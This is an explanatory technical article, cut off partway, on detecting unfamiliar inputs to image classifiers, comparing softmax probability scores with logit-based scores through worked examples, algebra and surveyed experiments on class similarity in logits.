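# Logits versus softmax scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

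## Logits, softmax and the task of rejecting unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on labelled examples of those classes, but some of the new images it then receives will show things that are not on the list. A food classifier, for instance, will eventually receive a selfie. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and argues that the system should reject such an image, or hand it to a person, instead of labelling it as a dish. Researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection because they treat the training images as a sample from a distribution, and the selfie comes from outside it.

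Many detection methods reuse numbers that the classifier already computes. Shortly before its output, the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. A detector can use either the logits or the probabilities, and many researchers consider the logits the better choice.

### From an image to a class

Take a toy classifier with three classes: cat, dog and truck. An image enters as a grid of pixel values, and the layers of the network transform it step by step into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. In a working network h has hundreds or thousands of entries. Here let it have two, h = (2, 1). For each class k the last layer holds a weight vector w_k and a single number b_k, the bias, both learned in training. The logit is

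z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where the dot means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. Suppose the weights are (2, 1) for cat, (1, 1) for dog and (−1, 1) for truck, and all biases are zero. The logits are then 5, 3 and −1. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. Softmax exponentiates each one and divides by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

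The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 0.4, so the probabilities are roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and the prediction is "cat". Exponentiation preserves order, so the class with the largest logit always has the largest probability. Logits and probabilities therefore give the same prediction, and the choice between them matters only for uses that depend on the size of the numbers.

If the input is a picture of a bicycle, the layers still produce a feature vector, the last layer still produces three logits, and softmax still turns them into three positive numbers that add up to 1. The classifier has no fourth output for "none of these", so it labels the bicycle a cat, a dog or a truck, whichever has the largest number. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) formally describes the classifier's probabilities as conditional on the image belonging to one of the known classes,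 and requires a separate score to indicate whether that condition holds.

With three classes, the largest softmax probability cannot fall below one third, however strange the image, and in practice it is often far higher. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

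One could add a fourth class, "other", and fill it with pictures of other things. Yang and colleagues describe several such methods, which often work well. But the results depend heavily on how closely the collected pictures match the unfamiliar ones that appear later, and nobody can collect examples of everything.

### What a detector has to do

The alternative is to leave the trained classifier alone and put a rule on top of it. The rule computes a familiarity score S(x) for an image x from the numbers the network produces, keeps the prediction if S(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold, and rejects the image otherwise. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) describes the usual way to set τ, which is to choose it so that a fixed share of familiar images, most often 95%, passes. This requires no unfamiliar images. Some works, including the large benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang,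 Yang and colleagues, 2023), flip the sign of the score, so that a high score means the image is unfamiliar and the rule rejects images above the threshold.

The literature mainly calls this task open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection. In open-set recognition, the system must classify images of known classes correctly and also detect images of classes that were absent from training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard experiment, which trains a system on K of a dataset's N classes and tests it on all N. Out-of-distribution detection experiments usually take the unfamiliar images from a different dataset. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, might have to reject the street-view house numbers in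 SVHN.

Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as the same problem, though open-set work discourages extra outlier data in training and out-of-distribution detection covers a wider range of learning tasks. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) provide some experimental support for this view in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They ran methods from both fields on both fields' tests and found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's.

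House numbers differ from animal photographs in what they show (semantic shift), but also in colours, textures and framing (covariate shift). Covariate shift can occur alone. For example, a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution. Vaze and colleagues object to the older open-set tests because one cannot tell whether a detector is responding to a new kind of object or to some low-level difference in the pictures. This matters for any claim about class similarity, because a detector could score very well on house numbers without using any information about which classes resemble each other.

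A different task is to find familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, such as a cat that it labels "dog". Hendrycks and Gimpel treat this as a separate problem, although they use the same score for both. Vaze and colleagues insist on the separation because open-set recognition is meant to detect whether an image shows something semantically new, and a classifier can be uncertain for other reasons. The operator of a medical system may be happy to have both unfamiliar and misclassified images flagged. In a test of unfamiliar-input detection, however, rejecting the mislabelled cat counts as an error, because cats were in the training set.

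### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score available, the largest softmax probability, which is 0.88 for the toy cat above. They presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017, and it has been the standard baseline since, under the name maximum softmax probability (MSP).

They concede that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence, because the exponential function turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The results can be badly off, as with the 91% for random noise. But the probabilities can still be used for detection, because unfamiliar images generally score lower than familiar ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the unfamiliar images (scenes and noise) had an average top probability of 74%. For the digit classifier, the average over several sources was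 89%. Even 89% can serve as a warning, but only because real digits tend to score higher still.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that uses all the probabilities, measuring how far they are from an even spread over the classes. Its results correlated highly with those of the maximum, and they kept the simpler rule. MSP requires no retraining and works with any softmax classifier, which largely explains why it became the point of comparison. Criticism of it usually concerns the conceded weakness. *Igeood* (2022), which proposes a rival detector, describes softmax distributions as typically spiky, with too much probability on one class, and presents this as a handicap for detection.

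### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector has scored 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar images as follows.

| Familiarity score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 13 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the table without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Each of the 18 familiar images at 0.95 scores higher than 19 unfamiliar ones (342 pairs), and each of the two lower-scoring familiar images scores higher than 13 (26 pairs). The familiar image therefore scores higher in 368 of the 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, an AUROC of 92%. Random scores would give 50%, and perfect separation 100%.

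FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. If the familiar images are the positive class, the detector must accept 19 of the 20, which puts the threshold at 0.60. It also accepts seven unfamiliar images, so FPR95 is 35%. If the unfamiliar images are the positive class, the detector must reject 19 of those 20, which means rejecting every image that scores 0.80 or below. This also rejects two familiar images, so FPR95 is 10%. Lower is better in both cases, and a useless detector scores about 95%. FPR95 therefore depends heavily on which class is called positive, whereas AUROC is 92% either way.

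Both conventions are in use. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, traced them through the literature and found papers that cite one another yet switch between the two without saying so. Recent papers still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes familiar inputs as the target, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, takes anomalous ones. FPR95 figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which convention each paper uses.

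Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other. The detector in the table rejects 10% of familiar images at its stricter threshold. If only one image in a thousand were unfamiliar, it would reject about 1,000 familiar images out of 10,000 images to catch nine or ten unfamiliar ones.

MSP did well by this measure in its first tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel report AUROCs of 96% for CIFAR-10, 90% for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 91% for the digits, each averaged over several kinds of unfamiliar image. The AUROCs for spotting misclassified familiar images were 93%, 87% and 97%, respectively. However, the unfamiliar images for the two CIFAR classifiers were scenes and random noise, which have little in common with the training classes.

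### Near and far unknowns

An unknown class can closely resemble a known one. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) lists "truck" from CIFAR-10 and "pickup truck" from CIFAR-100 among the pairs that most confused its detectors. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) builds such cases from CIFAR-100, which sorts its classes into families of five, such as orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. Models are trained on two classes from each family, and the other three serve as near unknowns. The far unknowns include house numbers, textures and noise.

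Vaze and colleagues built their near and far groups from the hierarchy of ImageNet, a large photograph collection in which an elephant is also a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. They measured the distance between two classes by the length of the path between them in that hierarchy, and picked 1,000 unknown classes close to the 1,000 training classes and 1,000 distant ones. The two detectors they tested scored 5 to 6 points lower in AUROC on the close group than on the distant one. Raising the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The similarity of the unknown classes to the training classes therefore seems to matter much more than their number.

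Not every near/far comparison supports this conclusion equally well. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, MSP reaches an AUROC of 76.0% on near unknowns and 85.2% on far ones for a classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But for ImageNet they sorted the test sets into "near" and "far" by how hard detectors found them, so part of that gap results from the sorting itself. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same groups. For CIFAR-100, they sorted the test sets by image content, and MSP did slightly better on the near unknowns (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%).

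### The question in three parts

MSP can also fail when known classes resemble each other. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) observe in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a classifier with many similar classes spreads its probability over them. If five dog breeds share the probability evenly, the largest value is 0.2, and MSP may reject an ordinary dog because its breed is hard to determine. They propose MaxLogit, which scores an image by its largest logit. An older method, OpenMax, compares the logits with those typical of a class.

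The broader argument for logits goes further than this. It holds that each logit shows how strongly an image resembles a class, that similar classes therefore respond together, and that softmax discards this information just when a detector could use it. The argument makes three claims, and they need separate tests:

1. Do the logits contain information about which classes resemble each other?
2. Does softmax destroy that information?
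3. Does a detector that uses it reject unfamiliar images more accurately?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The logits could contain a rich pattern of similarities that is still largely readable after softmax, or softmax could remove the pattern without making detection worse. A logit-based score might also beat MSP for an unrelated reason. Vaze and colleagues, who also recommend the largest logit, attribute its advantage to unfamiliar images tending to produce shorter feature vectors, a difference that softmax largely removes. This explanation depends on the overall magnitude of the scores, not the pattern across classes. A detector based only on the largest logit also does not directly use the rest of the pattern.

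## What softmax removes from the logit vector

The case for logits holds that softmax discards information about which classes an image resembles. A few lines of algebra show how much of this can be true. Add the same constant c to every logit, and every exponential grows by the same factor, exp(c):

exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) exp(z_i) / (exp(c) Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_i

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of softmax by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same, a property called shift invariance. In the toy classifier, the logits (5, 3, −1) and (105, 103, 99) both give "cat" a probability of 0.88, and the common offset of 100 can't be recovered from the probabilities.

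Softmax hides nothing else. Dividing one probability by another cancels the shared denominator, which leaves p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j), or

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

Anyone who has all K probabilities can therefore calculate the difference between any two logits. K logits amount to K − 1 independent differences plus one offset, and only the offset is missing. If an image of a cat raises the "dog" logit well above the "truck" logit, that gap is still there after softmax, although it now takes a logarithm to read it. The overall scale survives too, because doubling all the logits doubles all the differences and so changes the probabilities. (Papers sometimes use "magnitude" for both the scale and the offset, which makes this easy to miss.)

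Softmax preserves the pattern of similarities between classes, at least in exact arithmetic, but it can remove the absolute level of the response. For example, logits of (6, 5, 5) and (1, 0, 0) give identical probabilities. If logits measured resemblance on an absolute scale, the first image would resemble all three classes much more than the second image would, which would be very useful to a detector. But we can't tell from the algebra whether trained classifiers put this information in the offset.

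### Losses that softmax does not cause

MSP keeps only the largest probability and discards how the rest is divided among the other classes. If the largest is 0.73, the other 0.27 may be on one closely related class or spread over fifty unrelated ones. This loss comes from taking the maximum, so a detector can avoid it without going back to the logits. KL matching, for example, compares the whole probability vector with typical ones. MaxLogit also discards the other classes by taking a maximum, but it keeps the offset that softmax removes.

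Rounding causes a different loss. In single precision (32-bit), a computer stores the top probability as exactly 1 once the winning logit leads the others by about 17. This happens at about 8 in half precision (16-bit) and about 37 in double precision. Beyond that point a larger lead has no effect on MSP, which *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes as a drawback of softmax at limited precision. Small probabilities keep much more detail, because floating-point numbers are far more finely spaced near 0 than near 1. With two classes, images with leads of 20 and 30 both get an MSP of 1 in single precision, but their losing probabilities, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, remain distinct. A programmer can avoid the problem by computing log p directly from the logits.

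Saturation, which people often confuse with rounding, crowds the top probabilities together just below 1 without making them equal. It does not by itself harm a detector that compares scores with a threshold, because it preserves the order of the scores, and AUROC depends only on that order.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using one CIFAR-10 test image and one house number from SVHN. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits) were 11.19 and 7.11. The paper concludes that the energy score gives more useful information. The energy gap is easier to see, but a logit score improves detection only where it ranks images differently from the softmax score. Here both scores rank the CIFAR-10 image first, and a probability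 threshold of 0.995 would separate the two images just as well as an energy threshold of 9.

Saturation may still matter for inputs very far from the training data. *Know Your Limits* (2020) studies networks built from ReLUs, a common unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. It attributes detection failures in these networks to the combination of their piecewise linear form, the saturation of softmax, and the uncertainty measures in common use. Along a straight line leading away from the data, the logits eventually change at constant rates, so the gap between the largest logit and the others usually keeps growing and MSP approaches 1. However, the logits already contain this widening gap, and MaxLogit may well rise along with it.

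### How MSP, MaxLogit and energy are related

Liu and colleagues derive a simple connection between the three scores. MSP is the largest exponential divided by the sum of all of them, so taking the logarithm gives

log MSP = z_max − log Σ_j exp(z_j) = MaxLogit − energy score

(They define energy with the opposite sign, so their version has a plus sign.) Adding a constant to every logit raises both terms on the right by that constant, so their difference stays the same.

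The energy score is always larger than MaxLogit, by at most log K, and the excess depends on how close the other logits are to the largest. If one logit is far larger than the rest, the excess is almost zero. If two classes tie far above the others, it is about log 2, or 0.69. MSP depends only on this excess, so it measures only how far the largest logit stands above the others. Liu and colleagues object that familiar images tend to have both a higher MaxLogit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Separately, they relate the energy score to the probability density of the inputs.

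An invented example with four classes shows how the scores can disagree. The first image shows a hammerhead shark, which is one of the four classes, and the second shows a rock, which belongs to none of them.

| Image | Hammerhead | Great white | Cat | Baseball | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark (familiar) | 6.5 | 5.5 | −5.5 | −6.5 | 0.731 | 6.5 | 6.81 |
| Rock (unknown) | −1 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 0.984 | 4 | 4.02 |

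The shark image produces high logits for both shark classes, which then split the probability between them. The rock looks a little like a baseball and like nothing else on the list, so "baseball" gets nearly all the probability. MSP therefore wrongly ranks the rock as more familiar than the shark, while the two logit scores rank them correctly. The identity holds in both rows: 6.5 − 6.81 is −0.31, the logarithm of 0.731, and 4 − 4.02 is −0.02, the logarithm of 0.984.

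Softmax removes nothing that distinguishes these two images, because each row of logits adds up to zero and so both have the same offset. MSP fails here because it uses only one probability. The shark's full probability vector still shows that the logit for "hammerhead" is 1 above "great white" and 12 above "cat", whereas the rock's logit for "baseball" is only 5 above the next-highest classes.

An offset could also have made the logit scores misleading. Subtracting 3 from each of the shark's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but lowers MaxLogit to 3.5 and the energy score to 3.81, both below the rock's. Whether keeping the offset helps therefore depends on how it varies between familiar and unfamiliar images.

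### Does the offset carry information?

For many classifiers, there is reason to expect that the part of the logit vector softmax removes carries almost no information. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_t, where p_t is the softmax probability of the correct class t. The derivative of this loss with respect to logit i is p_i − 1 for the correct class and p_i for every other class. These derivatives add up to 0 because the probabilities add up to 1.

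Each logit is z_i = w_i · h + b_i, so the gradient for the weight vector w_i is the derivative for z_i multiplied by the feature vector h. Since the derivatives for the logits add up to zero, the gradients for the weight vectors do too. Plain gradient descent moves every weight by the same learning rate times its gradient, so whatever a step adds to the "cat" weights it subtracts from the other classes' weights, and the sum of all the weight vectors keeps its value from the random initialisation. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves this for the output layer of a language model, and shows that it still holds with momentum, a common variant of gradient descent that averages over past gradients.

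Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the same result from shift invariance. Adding the same vector to every class's weights does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Only weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, changes the weights in that direction, so the sum of the output weights decays exponentially towards zero at a rate that does not depend on the data. They checked this on VGG-16, an image classifier, trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

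Suppose, then, that both the weight vectors and the biases of the last layer add up to zero. The logits of an image add up to (Σ w_i) · h + Σ b_i, which is zero whatever h is. This applies to rocks and random noise just as much as to familiar sharks. The offset is then the same for every input, and the logits can be recovered in full from the probabilities:

z_i = log p_i − (1/K) Σ_j log p_j

The formula returns 6.5, 5.5, −5.5 and −6.5 for the shark's four probabilities. With two classes, MaxLogit and MSP always rank images the same way. The logits must be a and −a for some number a, so MaxLogit is |a| and MSP is 1 / (1 + exp(−2|a|)), and both rise with |a|. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ, as they do for the shark and the rock, but the difference comes entirely from taking the maximum.

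All of this is derived under several assumptions. The loss must depend on the logits only through softmax, the last layer must be linear, and the optimiser must use the same learning rate for every class. Weight decay must act on the last layer, including its biases, for long enough to erase the initial sum. Without weight decay, an offset remains that varies from image to image, but only through the random initial weights.

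Begon and Geurts (2021) made a similar argument in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* and measured the relevant quantities. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 450 epochs, using gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. The average weight vector had a length between 0.7 and 5 millionths, and the average bias was smaller. The winning logit averaged between 10 and 14. The offset in these networks was therefore negligible unless the feature vectors were enormous.

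Their results also allow a direct test of what the offset is worth to a detector. One of the scores they compared comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, who divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Begon and Geurts show that at T = 1000 the largest probability is approximately

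1/K + (z_max − z̄) / (TK)

where z̄ is the average logit. The score therefore ranks images by how far the winning logit lies above the average. Like every softmax output it is blind to the offset, and one can even calculate it from the ordinary probabilities, by raising each of them to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1.

If the offset helped detect unfamiliar inputs, the raw winning logit should beat the high-temperature softmax score. On CIFAR-10, across three networks and six sets of unfamiliar images, their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.4 points. Begon and Geurts left the bias out of the raw logit, which matters little here. Both scores can far outperform MSP. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, MSP reached an AUROC of 76.7%, the high-temperature score 84.6% and the raw logit 84.8%, so nearly all of the raw logit's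 eight-point advantage over MSP was available from the softmax probabilities.

### Optimisers that leave an offset

The derivation fails for Adam, a popular optimiser, because Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. In a three-class problem, the gradients for one feature might be −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add to zero. Adam's first step moves every weight by roughly the full learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so one weight goes up, two go down, and their sum changes.

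Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this offset in small language models, where each word or word fragment in the vocabulary is a class. After training with Adam, the length of the average output vector was 63% to 82% of the length of a typical output vector. A modified Adam that uses one shared measure of gradient size for the whole vocabulary reduced this to between 1% and 3%. They trace the offset to the very unequal frequencies of words, so it may be smaller in an image classifier whose classes are equally common. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the offset is zero in a classifier trained with Adam, which includes most vision transformers.

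A large offset may be uninformative. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as noise. The paper studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, using a detector that mixes each node's energy score with those of its neighbours. Training does not penalise an arbitrary offset, but the offset changes the energy score, and one node with an extreme score can distort the scores around it. The paper's method, NODESAFE, penalises variation in both the sum of the logits and the length of the logit vector during training. In one test on Cora, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, FPR95 fell from 73.2% to 25.6%. This test used both penalties, so it does not show how much of the harm came from the offset.

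### A detector trained on logits

The most direct evidence that the offset can help comes from Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*. They suspected that normalising the logits loses their absolute values, and therefore the offset. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits and compared its average logit on correctly classified digits with its average on other kinds of input, including random noise, CIFAR-10 photographs, pictures of clothing, and adversarial examples (images slightly altered to make the classifier fail). The average was highest for the correctly classified digits, and the difference was statistically significant in every comparison. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that unfamiliar images lack the patterns the network learned to detect, so its features respond weakly and all the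 logits are lower.

This does not conflict with the zero-sum argument, because the network was trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, much as Adam does.

They then built a detector, a small network with three layers that takes the ten logits as input and predicts whether the classification is correct. It learned from 5,000 familiar images and 700 images of each of the other kinds. They tested it on the digit classifier and on a CIFAR-10 classifier, against MSP and a method called Trust Score, which is based on nearby training examples. The AUROCs for MSP and the trained detector were:

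| Classifier | Images to detect | MSP | Detector trained on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gaussian noise | 24.1% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Uniform noise | 21.2% | 100.0% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Clothing | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 92.6% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 92.4% | 99.1% |

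MSP does unusually badly on the two noise tests for the digit classifier, scoring far below chance. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes MSP as usually modestly successful at this task. The two noise results account for most of the average gap between MSP and the trained detector in the digit experiment. Over all four kinds of unfamiliar image, MSP averages 59% and the trained detector almost 100%, but without the noise MSP averages 96%.

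Rounding alone cannot explain the failures on noise. At worst, it turns a correctly ordered pair of images into a tie, which AUROC counts as half correct. Exact arithmetic could therefore at most have doubled the 24.1% to 48.2%, which is still below chance, so the noise did produce more one-sided probabilities than the digits.

That leaves the offset and the maximum. The experiment can't separate their effects, because the trained detector received the offset and all ten logits while MSP had one probability. The offset plausibly contributed, since familiar digits had a higher average logit. But the detector also had a large advantage unrelated to softmax, because it had trained on examples of the same kinds of unfamiliar image that appeared in the test. Near-perfect scores are common with such training. Begon and Geurts also trained a linear classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar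 images, and for their CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 it reached an AUROC of at least 99.7% on four of the six unfamiliar sets.

On other tasks, the trained detector gained much less. For ordinary misclassified images, its AUROC was 87.8% against 86.3% for MSP on digits, and 69.8% against 67.6% on CIFAR-10. MSP did better on adversarial examples made with a method called DeepFool, by 95.0% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10. These images have an average top probability of only 54%, so the competition between classes reveals them.

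Aigrain and Detyniecki conclude that logits, unlike softmax probabilities, provide relevant information for detecting all these failures. Their comparison does not establish that the probabilities lack this information, because they never gave the probabilities to the same detector. A fair control would train a second copy of the detector on the same images, with the ten values of log p_i as input. Those values preserve every difference between the logits and lack only the offset, so any remaining gap in performance between the two copies would measure how much detection depends on the offset that softmax removes.

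## Why visually similar classes have correlated logits

Softmax keeps every difference between logits, so it would preserve a pattern of class similarity. The toy classifier from the first section shows why trained classifiers might produce such a pattern. Its weight vectors are (2, 1) for cat, (1, 1) for dog and (−1, 1) for truck. Suppose the first entry of the feature vector h measures how furry the image looks. If this entry rises from 2 to 3, the logits change from 5, 3 and −1 to 7, 4 and −2. The cat logit rises by 2 and the dog logit by 1 because both classes have positive weights on fur, while the truck logit falls by 1 because its weight is negative.

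### Weight vectors that point in similar directions

Cosine similarity measures how similar the directions of two vectors are. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The weight vectors for cat and dog have a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0 for dog and truck and −0.32 for cat and truck.

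Over a collection of images, the covariance of two logits is

Cov(z_i, z_j) = w_iᵀ Σ w_j

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the entries of the feature vector vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between two logits is exactly the cosine similarity of their weight vectors. The cat and dog logits then have a correlation of 0.95.

Real features have unequal variances. Suppose the second entry of h has nine times the variance of the first. The dog and truck logits then have a correlation of 0.8, even though their weight vectors are at right angles. The second entry has a weight of 1 for every class, so it shifts all the logits equally, and softmax removes this shift. A high correlation between two logits is therefore evidence that the classes are similar only if it exceeds the correlation between unrelated classes.

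One can also think of a weight vector as a template. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, relate the logit to the squared distance between the features and the template. Leaving out the bias,

z_k = ½ (‖h‖² + ‖w_k‖² − ‖h − w_k‖²)

The first term is the same for every class and the second usually varies little between classes, so the class with the highest logit is the one with the nearest template. An image close to the cat template is also fairly close to the dog template. Because the first term depends on the length of the feature vector, a logit reflects that length as well as resemblance to the template.

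Training tends to produce this geometry. At the start, the classifier gives every class about the same probability. If each class has the same number of images, the gradient from the previous section then moves each weight vector in the direction of its class's average features minus the average features of all images. Cats and dogs differ from the overall average in similar ways, so their weight vectors start moving in similar directions. Once the classifier can tell both from trucks, most of its remaining errors come from confusing cats with dogs, so further training pushes their weight vectors apart.

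Filus and Żarski (2025) observed both phases in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*. They trained six networks for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and tracked the cosine similarities of the output weights. For each class, they averaged its similarity to the closest 5% of classes. This average rose, peaked after about 15 epochs in convolutional networks and about 40 in vision transformers, then fell before levelling off.

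### The shark pattern in AlexNet

The best-known illustration of related logits comes from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015), which introduced OpenMax. Bendale and Boult used a pre-trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network that classified about 57% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. They call its logit vector the "activation vector" and the layer that produces it the penultimate layer, because they count softmax as the last one.

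Their first figure shows logit vectors as coloured strips. Each strip covers the first 450 ImageNet classes from left to right and has ten rows, one for each crop of the image. The strips are grouped into four classes: baseball, hammerhead shark, great white shark and scuba diver. Each group has strips for the class average, a real image of the class, an image from an unknown class that AlexNet assigned to the group's class, and a "fooling" image that an algorithm built to score highly for that class.

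The image of a real hammerhead also produces high logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not for dogs or baseballs. Bendale and Boult attribute this to shared visual features, including the animals' surroundings. The fooling images lack this pattern because the algorithm raised the score of one class without adjusting the scores of similar classes. The logits of similar classes are therefore correlated for natural images, but the weights do not enforce this for every possible input. The unknown images, such as a photograph of rocks that AlexNet labelled a baseball, also differ visibly from the class averages.

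This is thin evidence for a general claim, because it comes from visual inspection of four classes, two of them sharks, in one network. Bendale and Boult only "hypothesize" that most categories have a relatively consistent pattern of related responses.

Their supplement covers all 1,000 classes. For each class, they averaged the logit vectors of its correctly classified training images to get a mean activation vector, then mapped the distance between every pair of these averages. A small distance means that two classes typically produce similar logits. OpenMax rejects images by their distance from these averages, and they used the map to explain why most of its errors occur among finely divided categories. However, they gave no summary statistic for the map and did not compare its distances with any independent measure of similarity.

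### Measurements across many classes

Other researchers have made such comparisons, usually with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from "entity" down to terms like "golden retriever". *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) used a neural network to derive a vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, it ranked the other 999 twice, by vector similarity and by WordNet similarity. The correlations between the two rankings were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 across nine measures of WordNet similarity. These vectors are not logits, so the result supports the claim about features more directly than the claim about the output layer.

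In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) took eight networks trained on Mini-ImageNet and linked each network's classes in a tree that keeps the strongest cosine similarities between their output weights. For every linked pair, they looked up the depth in WordNet of the most specific common ancestor. The average depth was between 7.1 and 7.6, compared with about 8.5 for trees built from WordNet's own similarities. In WordNet, "object" is at depth 3, "animal" at 7 and "mammal" at 10, so any two animals share an ancestor at depth 7 or deeper. The paper gives no figure for randomly linked classes, so it is hard to say how impressive an average of 7 is.

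Filus and Żarski compared the weight similarities with both WordNet and the networks' mistakes. Agreement with WordNet rose steeply during roughly the first 25 epochs, then slipped a little and stabilised. They measured agreement as the cosine between two tables with no negative entries, which would be well above zero even for unrelated tables, so its changes are more informative than its level. Late in training, a wrongly predicted class was on average about a quarter of the way down the list of classes ordered by WordNet similarity to the correct one. Random mistakes would land about halfway down.

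A moderate correlation with WordNet may understate how much structure the weights have, because a classifier learns from the appearance of images, while WordNet organises classes by meaning. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) found that visual and semantic similarity are related but far from interchangeable. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) extracted class similarities from a network's outputs and found the football helmet among the closest classes to the soccer ball, though WordNet places the two far apart. For the Egyptian cat, the network's outputs and WordNet gave similar neighbours.

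Filus and colleagues also found less obvious links between classes. One network linked coral reefs with the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, and with boletes, mushrooms that grow in coral-like clumps. Another linked the toucan with the green mamba, perhaps because both have green markings and live in similar places. Two classes are "similar" here if they share features the network uses, which can include the background.

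In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used a classifier for JFT, an internal Google dataset with 100 million images and 15,000 labels. To find groups of classes that the network confuses, they computed the covariance matrix of its predictions and clustered the columns. One cluster contained several kinds of bridge (and "chimney"), another contained car models such as the Opel Astra and the Mazda Familia, and a third contained tea parties, Easter and baby showers. Because they used the network's predictions rather than its logits, the result suggests that the groups were still recognisable after softmax.

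### What a student network learns from wrong answers

The same paper is best known for knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". If the teacher's scores for the wrong classes were noise, copying them should not help the student much.

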